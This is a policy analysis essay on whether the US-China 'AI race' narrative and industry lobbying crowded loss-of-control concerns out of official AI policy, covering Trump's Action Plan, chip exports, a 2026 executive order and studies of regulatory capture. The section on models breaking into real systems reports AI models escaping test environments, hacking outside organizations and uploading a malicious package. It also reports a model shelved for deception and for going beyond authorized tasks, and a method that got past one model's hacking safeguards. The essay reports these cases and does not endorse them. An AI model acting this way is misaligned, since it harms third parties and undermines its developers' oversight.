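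The Plan sets no budget for this research and requires nothing of developers. *Seven key features of Trump's AI plan*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is therefore generous in treating a call for "major investment" in the research as central to the Plan. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic praises the research section but regrets that the Plan does not require companies to report publicly on their safety tests.

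Still, officials included research on interpretability and control in a document called "Winning the Race", even though neither OpenAI nor Google had asked for it and Anthropic had asked only for a study. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that commercial framings simply erase the subject from government texts.

### From reaching AGI to selling chips

The Trump administration kept talking about a race with China but changed its definition of winning. Under Biden, the goal had increasingly been to reach AGI before China did, and denying China chips served that goal. In late 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

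The race to AGI suited American AI labs and some investors. In an essay that year, Amodei proposed that a group of democracies build AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips and offer AI's benefits to countries that joined them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. The fund came to manage more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

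Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction" and told a conference in September 2025 that he measured success by market share (Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*). Sacks defined winning as the world running on American technology. If the goal is market share, American companies lose customers whenever Washington refuses to let chips be sold, and Huawei gets an opening to supply them.

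Nvidia had the most to gain from this change. In March, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), no major technology company had dared to suggest that China should get America's leading AI hardware. Jensen Huang then lobbied Trump in person over the H20, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips. Trump dropped the ban in July and later agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials took offense and told companies not to buy the H20, so the permission at first brought Nvidia little in sales. In December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, for a 25 percent share.

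The episode is unusually good evidence of a company's influence, because a named executive made a specific argument to the president and the policy changed soon afterward. But Huang's argument also had some merit. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that the controls slowed Chinese laboratories in the short run but gave China a strong incentive to make its own chips. Amodei thought the trade was terrible, and Anthropic pointed out that no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, which matters for running reasoning models. Anthropic also competed with the companies that would buy the chips.

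The Plan combines both versions. It calls for new controls on parts for chipmaking machines and for ways to verify where advanced chips are. It also calls for exporting the whole American "technology stack", from chips to applications, to any country that joins "America's AI alliance". Nvidia, AMD and the American cloud companies stood to benefit from the exports. By October, the Commerce Department was asking the public how companies should form export consortia and what federal support they needed (Federal Register, 2025).

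The two versions also affect attention to loss of control differently. People who believe AGI is near have good reason to worry about controlling it, even if they rush to build it, while those who think it is far off can treat the question as premature. The change may therefore have made policymakers in Washington both less frantic and less interested in loss of control.

### Is China racing for AGI?

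China's AI+ Initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025, is the country's most comprehensive AI strategy. According to Transformer, it contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. Its main goal is to spread AI through industry, to help the economy and cope with an aging population. The latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, promises to "explore development paths" for general AI but does not commit the country to any of them. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require.

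Chan describes the Chinese leadership as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He is also one of Transformer's experts, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think a system must first be able to act in the physical world.

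The best argument that China is racing toward AGI starts with those companies. China's government doesn't need its own AGI program if private firms are already pursuing the goal, and it could quickly take over their work if they came close. Low spending may reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of desire, which would mean American controls are working. The city of Beijing has had measures to promote AGI since 2023. A government would also have good reason to omit a military AGI project from its published plans. R. David Edelman, a former Obama adviser who speaks on the same Brookings podcast as Chan, dislikes the word "race" but considers racing "more baked into" policy in China than in the United States, where it often serves to justify decisions after the fact.

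These points show that China could join a race to AGI and that some of its companies already have, but not that its government has organized one. In Axios' sponsored interview *Inside the AI race*, Joel Kaplan of Meta says the Chinese are "all in on AI and super intelligence", which goes well beyond the published evidence. A contest over exports, chips and military uses is much better documented, but it offers less reason to cut corners on the most dangerous systems.

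American claims about the race may also affect Chinese policy. The Plan begins by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI (quoted in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025). It came out while the China specialist Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

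### State laws and campaign money

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without a federal law to replace them. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Some had other motives. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, supported a moratorium a year after signing one of the country's broadest AI laws.

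On July 1, the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. Attorneys general from 40 states had opposed it, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about protections for children and musicians. Anthropic had called it "too blunt an instrument". Objections from officials protecting their own powers and constituents easily outweighed the China argument. Loss of control was a minor theme in the debate, but the ban would have blocked state laws on that too.

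In December, Trump tried again without Congress, signing an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws his administration considered onerous. The order was weaker than the ban would have been, because an executive order cannot override state law by itself.

The industry also began spending heavily on elections. In August 2025, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political action committee called Leading the Future. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Meta started two committees, one for California and one for candidates in other states. The company also funded the American Edge Project, whose advertisements warned voters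 about the race with China. According to Transformer, the project's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead".

Such a committee can influence legislators without winning many elections, because candidates may avoid a subject to keep it from funding their opponents. The $100 million also shows that companies did not think the race narrative had already settled the question of state laws.

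### Abiri's case against deregulating to win

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, sets aside the question of whether the race is real. He asks whether weaker rules would help a country win it. He calls the belief that they would the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it depends on three assumptions:

1. A lead gained by moving faster will last.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
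3. The extra speed adds more to national security than the missing rules take away.

Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. Against the second, he cites research on environmental law, which has generally found that regulation does little damage to competitiveness and can encourage innovation. Against the third, he argues that deregulation would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, make biological weapons easier to develop after that, and eventually lead countries to deploy AGI they cannot control. He calls this "mutually assured deregulation" because each country's attempt to get ahead would leave all of them more exposed.

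The evidence on whether leads last is weaker than it looks. Two countries can be close on benchmarks but far apart in computing power or in the number of systems they can run. Short leads also weaken Abiri's argument, because a rule that delays developers by a few months could erase an advantage that lasts only that long. Environmental law is an imperfect guide, since a car factory rarely loses its market because of a three-month delay. His argument about AGI is stronger. A country that takes a rival's customers gains what the rival loses, but a system that nobody can control endangers the country that built it, regardless of who finished first.

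Defenders of the new policy can reply that competitiveness is a legitimate aim of government. Growth pays for hospitals and armies, and voters can reasonably choose leaders who promise more of it. A democracy that depends on an authoritarian rival for an essential technology is also less secure, a concern that Abiri does not dismiss. Much of what the 2025 Plan deregulates is unrelated to model safety. Faster permits for power lines, for example, do not remove any check on what an AI system may do, though they may harm the environment.

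This reply justifies counting competitiveness as a benefit, but not assuming that every safety rule reduces it. The requirement in Biden's order to report safety tests cost very little compared with training a frontier model, and no one has shown that it put any American company behind a Chinese one. A ten-year ban on state AI laws would have sacrificed much more, because it would have ruled out state protections against systems that nobody had yet built.

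## 2026: the China argument meets oversight proposals and safety incidents

Anthropic announced one such system, Mythos, in April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners, in a program called Project Glasswing. Within weeks, some of Trump's officials wanted the government to examine models like it before release.

People who opposed slowing AI down were meanwhile invoking China more often. In early May, Capelouto (2026) reported in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that allies of the technology industry had criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's "existential threat" with two Chinese scholars. *Wired* had found that a group backed by technology figures was paying influencers for videos casting China as a technological threat. Sanders's critics used the China argument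 against a discussion of the risk itself, whereas it is usually used against regulation.

### The draft that Trump did not sign

The order that Trump was due to sign on May 21 was short, and most of it concerned the government's own computers. According to the leaked text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, agencies would have had 30 days to start strengthening federal networks, and the Treasury would have set up a clearinghouse with AI companies to find and patch software flaws. The part about AI models would have worked like this:

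1. Within 60 days, agencies would develop a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer could ask whether a model it was building was covered.
3. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
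4. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

Companies could decline to take part, and the draft expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, considered the draft about as mild as a serious response to the risks could be, but they still took its drawbacks seriously. A laboratory that took part would release its models later than one that did not, and officials who help choose early partners could favor some companies. It was also unclear whether the government had enough staff to review every model, since companies had recently released six in three months.

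The draft covered only one danger, cyberattacks. Biden's definition of a dangerous model had included the evasion of human control. Under Trump's draft, a model that constantly deceived its operators would not have been a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. In another section, Trump would have told prosecutors to pursue people who use AI agents to access data illegally. Because that section addresses break-ins with a person behind them, it would not help much with an agent that broke in without being asked.

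### Who stopped it

Trump publicly cited the lead over China and the "tremendous numbers of jobs" that AI was bringing in, and said that the order "could have been a blocker" (Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) has the fullest quotation). He did not specify which provisions he disliked. Binkley and O'Brien report that two days earlier, Vice President Vance had told reporters that Trump wanted to win the AI race against all other countries, and that the administration was "trying to balance that safety against innovation".

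The accounts of who persuaded Trump come from anonymous sources. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) cites a senior White House official and two other people. By their account, David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, took part in a review of the draft that week and seemed happy with it. On Wednesday night he began to worry that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory, and on Thursday morning he called Trump without telling White House staff. He reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, and that reviews would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Trump gave reporters much the same reason that day. Sacks did not respond to a request for comment.

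The *Washington Post* reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called. Semafor also named both men and reported that the opponents had found allies at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office. Musk denied this, writing that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said that Zuckerberg had talked to Trump only afterward, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. The evidence that Sacks intervened is therefore stronger than the evidence that Musk or Zuckerberg did, but it still depends on anonymous officials, some of whom may have been angry with him.

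Four people told Cai and colleagues that Trump delayed the signing partly because several chief executives, invited at short notice, could not come. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that a government official gave Axios another reason, that the order was unnecessary and just something that "doomers" wanted. This complaint was odd because the draft did not address the risk that people called doomers mainly worry about.

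The industry was divided over the order. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had publicly supported cooperation with the government on safe deployment. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic also favored the voluntary system. Others had lobbied to cut the 90 days to 14. *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (Reuters, 2026) reports that industry advocates feared the order would reduce profits by delaying new models. Sacks's argument about China therefore matched the commercial interests of some companies, but two of the developers with the most advanced models had been willing to accept the order.

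### Twelve days later

On June 2, Trump signed an order with the same title and almost the same text, this time in private. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes: the order cut the government's period of access from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. Trump kept the classified test, the joint choice of partners and the exclusive focus on hacking.

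Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks won the shorter period, and that he and an official at the National Economic Council had pushed for the sentence ruling out licensing. The leaked May draft already contained that sentence word for word, so it did not result from the postponement. On paper, opponents had used the race with China to shorten a voluntary procedure by 60 days.

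Those 60 days may have mattered in practice. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who works at the lobbying firm BGR, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle of delaying the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

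Trump had several reasons to change his mind. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a White House faction, reportedly including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that wanted the order signed. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to go further and require testing. Kahn also cites a poll by the Future of Life Institute in which 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87 percent wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. The majorities were large, but the poll should be read with some caution because the institute campaigns for such rules.

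Some officials had wanted mandatory vetting of every new model, which Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared to the approval of new drugs (Mitchell (2026), in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*). The China argument may have helped to defeat mandatory testing, but it did not prevent a testing program. Trump kept the language of the race in the order that created the program. In the White House text, he credits American leadership in AI to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and promises to enhance "our global AI dominance".

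### Washington withdraws two models

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos 5 model with safeguards against hacking. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving any foreign national access to either model, even those it employed in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

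Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. In one case, the model had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method it had seen revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the restrictions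 also shut out people defending the networks of America's partners.

The legal basis was new. The Commerce Department had long held that using software over the internet is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department also cited rules about military intelligence in particular countries to require a license for foreigners everywhere.

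On June 26, after two weeks of private talks, Lutnick let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had added a safeguard against the reported method and agreed to tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the license requirement back. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request.

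A simple account of capture does not predict any of this. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, observers offer three explanations:

- Some thought the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using them.
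- Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, could not tell whether this was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery".
- Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic's habit of describing its own models as dangerous. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," he wrote.

The limits on OpenAI suggest that punishment was not the whole explanation, although OpenAI received only a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. Girnus's explanation also complicates the old charge that companies warn of danger to advertise their products, because it implies that Anthropic's warnings helped to take its two best models off the market for nearly three weeks.

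Both sides appealed to the race with China. Lutnick cited the threat from China to stop an American company from selling its product. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that Chinese-born researchers would leave American laboratories and go home. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on new models could help Chinese rivals win. Ball noted the contradiction in selling advanced chips to China while keeping the best American models from Britain. Fortune (2026) reported that when the department let some organizations use Mythos again, its spokesman said it had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". In Europe, the episode became an argument for sovereign AI.

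The race narrative can therefore justify restraint as well as speed, at least when the danger is that an enemy will get the technology. Lutnick's stated concern was misuse by foreign states, and he did not claim that the models had done anything their users had not asked for.

### A voluntary framework that nobody could read

By July, the administration was deciding which companies could have the newest models, two people told CNBC. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). In early August, officials reportedly finished the framework that Trump had ordered, but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with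 very different politics, had reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had already seen it, but that the government had largely left out developers of open models. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

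This arrangement looks more like Stigler's model of capture, in which regulation protects established firms, than anything that happened in May did. Newcomers have to guess at rules that other companies know and can plan around. But Anthropic and OpenAI had lost sales because of the government's interventions, and both had supported a more open process than the one they got.

### Models that broke into real systems

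On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models were taking hacking tests without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

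Other disclosures followed in August and September. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access for this test (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

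In July, Anthropic had mostly described its incidents as security failures involving a faulty test environment and unauthorized access. On September 9, it published an alignment assessment in which it called the models' behavior misaligned. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The company found no attempt at concealment. It also disclosed a fourth incident that its first search had missed, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It agreed to give METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

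The two descriptions imply different remedies. Engineers can fix the connection if the problem is a faulty test environment, but if the model tends to ignore signs that it is harming real people, it may do so again after the next mistake, and the developer has to change the model. The incidents are still a mild form of misalignment, because testers had asked for hacking and had told the models that nothing was real, so the models were pursuing an assigned goal in the wrong place. The incidents also fall well short of loss of control, because the developers could stop the models and study what had happened.

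Later in September, OpenAI provided the clearest example of a company treating misalignment as a reason to wait when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

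OpenAI delayed a new model because of its own tests, giving up early sales while rivals released their models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, but it shows that a company can hold back a model on alignment grounds and still compete. In 2025, OpenAI had told the White House that state safety laws would help China.

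### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump was slower to change his language. On September 14, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). On October 4, he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). In early November, he said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026).

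China was still part of Trump's reasoning, but a smaller part than in May. It had been a reason not to sign a voluntary order, and now it limited how strict the guardrails could be. He kept that limit low. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). The incidents, the election and his advisers could each have softened his tone, and the order of events doesn't show which of them did.

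On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham addressed control more directly, calling for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI and warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Under his proposal, Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The prime minister's office published the proposal as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026).

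Burnham meant human control over AI systems, a meaning that had disappeared from Nvidia's sales material on sovereign AI. His predecessors had cited only examples of misuse when they renamed the safety institute in 2025, so his speech brought loss of control back to the center of the British government's statements about AI. A British law may take longer. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, although a parliamentary committee had called in September for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

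A week before Burnham's announcement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026).

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

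The United States and China had both endorsed the Bletchley declaration three years earlier, but neither signed the Paris Call, which contains more practical promises. Their absence is what one would expect from the narrative that the two countries are racing, though each could have had other objections. France did sign, which is a change of emphasis for a government that had fought binding rules for Mistral in 2023 and renamed the Paris summit in 2025 to stress action over safety.

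### What voters decided

In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. AI had become a prominent issue, and candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and to be the subject of hearings and subpoenas.

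Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found little sign that AI had decided votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. But it reported that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favor safety rules did well. Transformer's main funder also supports work on AI risk, so the outlet may have been inclined to notice this pattern in the campaign results.

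The industry had spent heavily to warn that regulation would help China, but it clearly did not get the Congress it wanted. It is harder to tell whether voters rejected the argument, because a group that had backed Republicans would have done badly in a Democratic landslide whatever people thought about AI. An AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), is more direct evidence that the public did not want AI to develop as quickly as the industry did.

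Little of this concerned loss of control. A voter angry about an electricity bill may support slower data center construction without having any view on misalignment, and a Congress elected on jobs and chatbots could spend its time on those issues. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but any bill would still need Trump's signature.

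## What the evidence shows about crowding out

A single episode, such as the veto of SB 1047, can show how an argument worked once. To find out whether such arguments work in general, researchers have counted narratives in news articles, citations in letters to regulators and goals in national strategies. These counts test several assumptions behind the claim that commercial framings crowded out official attention to loss of control. They do not measure crowding out directly, because they do not track that attention from year to year.

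### Narratives in the news

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms by which companies can capture regulation, from private meetings to retaliation against whistleblowers. They read 100 news articles on AI regulation and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. In 49 of the articles, they found at least one narrative justifying the influence.

The most common narrative, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles. Complaints about red tape came next, with 15 percent. Appeals to the national interest, including talk of an "AI race" and warnings about falling behind, ranked third. Their share must be between 12 and 15 percent, since competitiveness came fourth with 12. The race narrative was common in this sample but not dominant. Complaints about regulation that any industry might make, whether or not it faced Chinese competition, were at least as frequent.

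The percentages depend heavily on how the team chose the articles. It drew 25 at random from a set that researchers had collected and shared in a private forum, partly because the articles concerned capture. The other 75 came from Google News searches for AI policy in the United States, the EU and Britain around the time of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. The team kept only Reuters articles whose headlines contained words such as "Nvidia", "Musk", "CEO" or "antitrust". Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles researchers had collected but in 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 24 percent of the first group and 13 percent of the second. The Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary coverage, although the headline filter favors stories about large companies.

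Deciding what counted as capture was also hard. Two people annotated each of the 100 articles separately. They chose identical mechanisms for only 21 articles, agreed in part on 44, and did not agree at all on 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to handle ambiguous material, but another team might well arrive at a different total from 249. The agreement figures cover only the mechanisms. The annotators described the narratives in their own words, and the team grouped them afterward.

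Birhane and colleagues write that their results "do not speak to potential correlations or causal effects" between the mechanisms and what regulators did. Their closest measure of adoption is a category for governments that repeat industry's framing. This category appeared alongside the competitiveness narrative in eight articles, but a minister who talks about competitiveness may have gotten the idea from an economist or a party program. Another category covers companies that play down risks, but no category covers whether a government then paid less attention to those risks.

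In the Reuters articles, the average number of mechanisms rose from about two in late 2023 and spring 2024 to about three in early 2025. Companies may have become more active, or reporters may have become more interested in their activity after technology executives appeared prominently around the new American president.

### Evidence in letters to regulators

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described "information capture", in which companies gain an advantage by supplying regulators with more technical material than anyone else can match. If that were happening in AI policy, companies' comments to federal agencies should be full of evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. It uses a language model to extract each commenter's cited sources and adjusts for comment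 length.

Businesses cited fewer sources than every group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups each cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Government bodies cited about twice as many as businesses, and trade associations about two-thirds more. The difference was largest for research articles, which universities cited at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. Most of the sources businesses cited were websites.

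This is good evidence against the idea that companies win by overwhelming officials with studies, at least in public comments, but much weaker evidence against the influence of framing. A company that wants officials to see AI as a race needs them to accept a premise, and citations may add little support for it. For example, OpenAI's warning to the White House about copyright and the AI race was a prediction that no citation could have proved.

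Companies may also leave the citing of sources to their trade associations. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally while their associations argue in the terms regulators use. Firms also reach officials through lobbying, testimony and the press, which a count of footnotes does not measure.

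Civil society groups as well as businesses offered self-interested evidence. Of the 38 organizations that accounted for 55 percent of the cases in which commenters cited their own work, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, though, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed.

Tran and colleagues did not measure how officials responded to any of this, and earlier research on other kinds of federal rules is mixed. Some of the studies they review found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 rules found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

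*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined government consultations on AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia, and concluded that officials did not appear responsive to the comments. In the American case, a Commerce Department consultation on open weights, individuals wrote 74 percent of the comments and firms wrote 9 percent. The report that followed suited Meta, but clearly not because companies had submitted more comments than everyone else. If officials mostly ignore public comments, the comments may be poor evidence of anyone's influence, including industry's.

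### What governments say they want

National strategies show more directly what governments prioritize. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded the goals, methods and principles in 74 national strategies. Becoming a leader in AI was a goal in 59, human rights in 23 and national security in 15. Ethical use was a principle in 68, but fewer than 30 strategies focused on legislation and regulation. Loss of control is not among the goals and principles they give counts for.

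Many governments endorse ethics as a principle and pursue competitiveness as a goal. The ambition to lead appears throughout the period since the first strategies came out in 2017. Nvidia began promoting sovereign AI to investors and governments in late 2023, so its campaign cannot have created that ambition, though it may have influenced how governments tried to fulfill it. Faveri and Bhasin read only strategies available in English and left out documents about a single sector, such as defense. They suggest that the low count for national security may reflect leaving out those documents, since many countries have separate security strategies.

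The evidence for the United States is more detailed. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score how thoroughly 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 covered each of 24 risks. The documents gave the most attention to risks related to system security, robustness and governance, and very little to environmental harm and the dangers of many AI systems interacting. Most mentions of any risk were brief, and for nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described detailed measures against it.

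Those results suggest that federal officials have paid more attention to technical reliability than one would expect if they were only promoting AI. But they can't show a decline, because Hung and colleagues pooled six years of documents from three presidential terms. The collection also includes bills that never passed, so it measures what officials and legislators wrote about more than what they did.

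One study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff 2024), did follow competing framings over time. It examined about five million tweets on AI by members of the public from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 by members of Congress. Of the congressional tweets, 417 framed AI in terms of innovation, 413 ethics and 187 competition with other countries. Although Eric Schmidt was promoting the idea of a race with China within government during those years, members of Congress used the ethics framing more than twice as often as the competition framing.

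Schiff then tested whether public attention predicted what Congress tweeted about later. It did when people talked about AI in general or about its economic promise, but not when they talked about ethics. Ethics was a popular subject in Congress, but the public did not seem able to influence legislators on it. That could help explain how a widely discussed concern can still lose when a decision is made. The study covers only tweets, and it did not treat safety as a separate framing because that framing became prominent later.

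### Eight official texts compared

The table below compares a small set of official texts to illustrate what a direct test of crowding out would involve. It shows whether each text mentions loss of control or misalignment, whether it appeals to a race or to sovereignty, and whether it attaches money or a legal duty to either.

| Text | Loss of control or misalignment | Race or sovereignty | Money or duty |
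|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Yes: models that evade human control through deception | American leadership, but not a race | Duty to report safety tests |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Yes: models that copy themselves | No | None; the code is voluntary |
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Yes: problems of control and alignment | No | None |
| Canada's budget, April 2024 | Only in general terms, as risks of advanced AI | Sovereign computing | C$50 million for a safety institute and C$2 billion for computing |
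| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes, in the preamble | European leadership, but not a race | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| G7 Statement on AI for Prosperity, June 2025 | No; the word "safety" never appears | Mainly prosperity and adoption | Promises on adoption and energy, but no safety duty |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes, as a subject for research | A race, beginning with the title | Federal land and faster permits for data centers; no budget for research on control |
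| Trump's executive order, June 2026 | No; the model tests cover only hacking | "Global AI dominance" | Voluntary government access before release |

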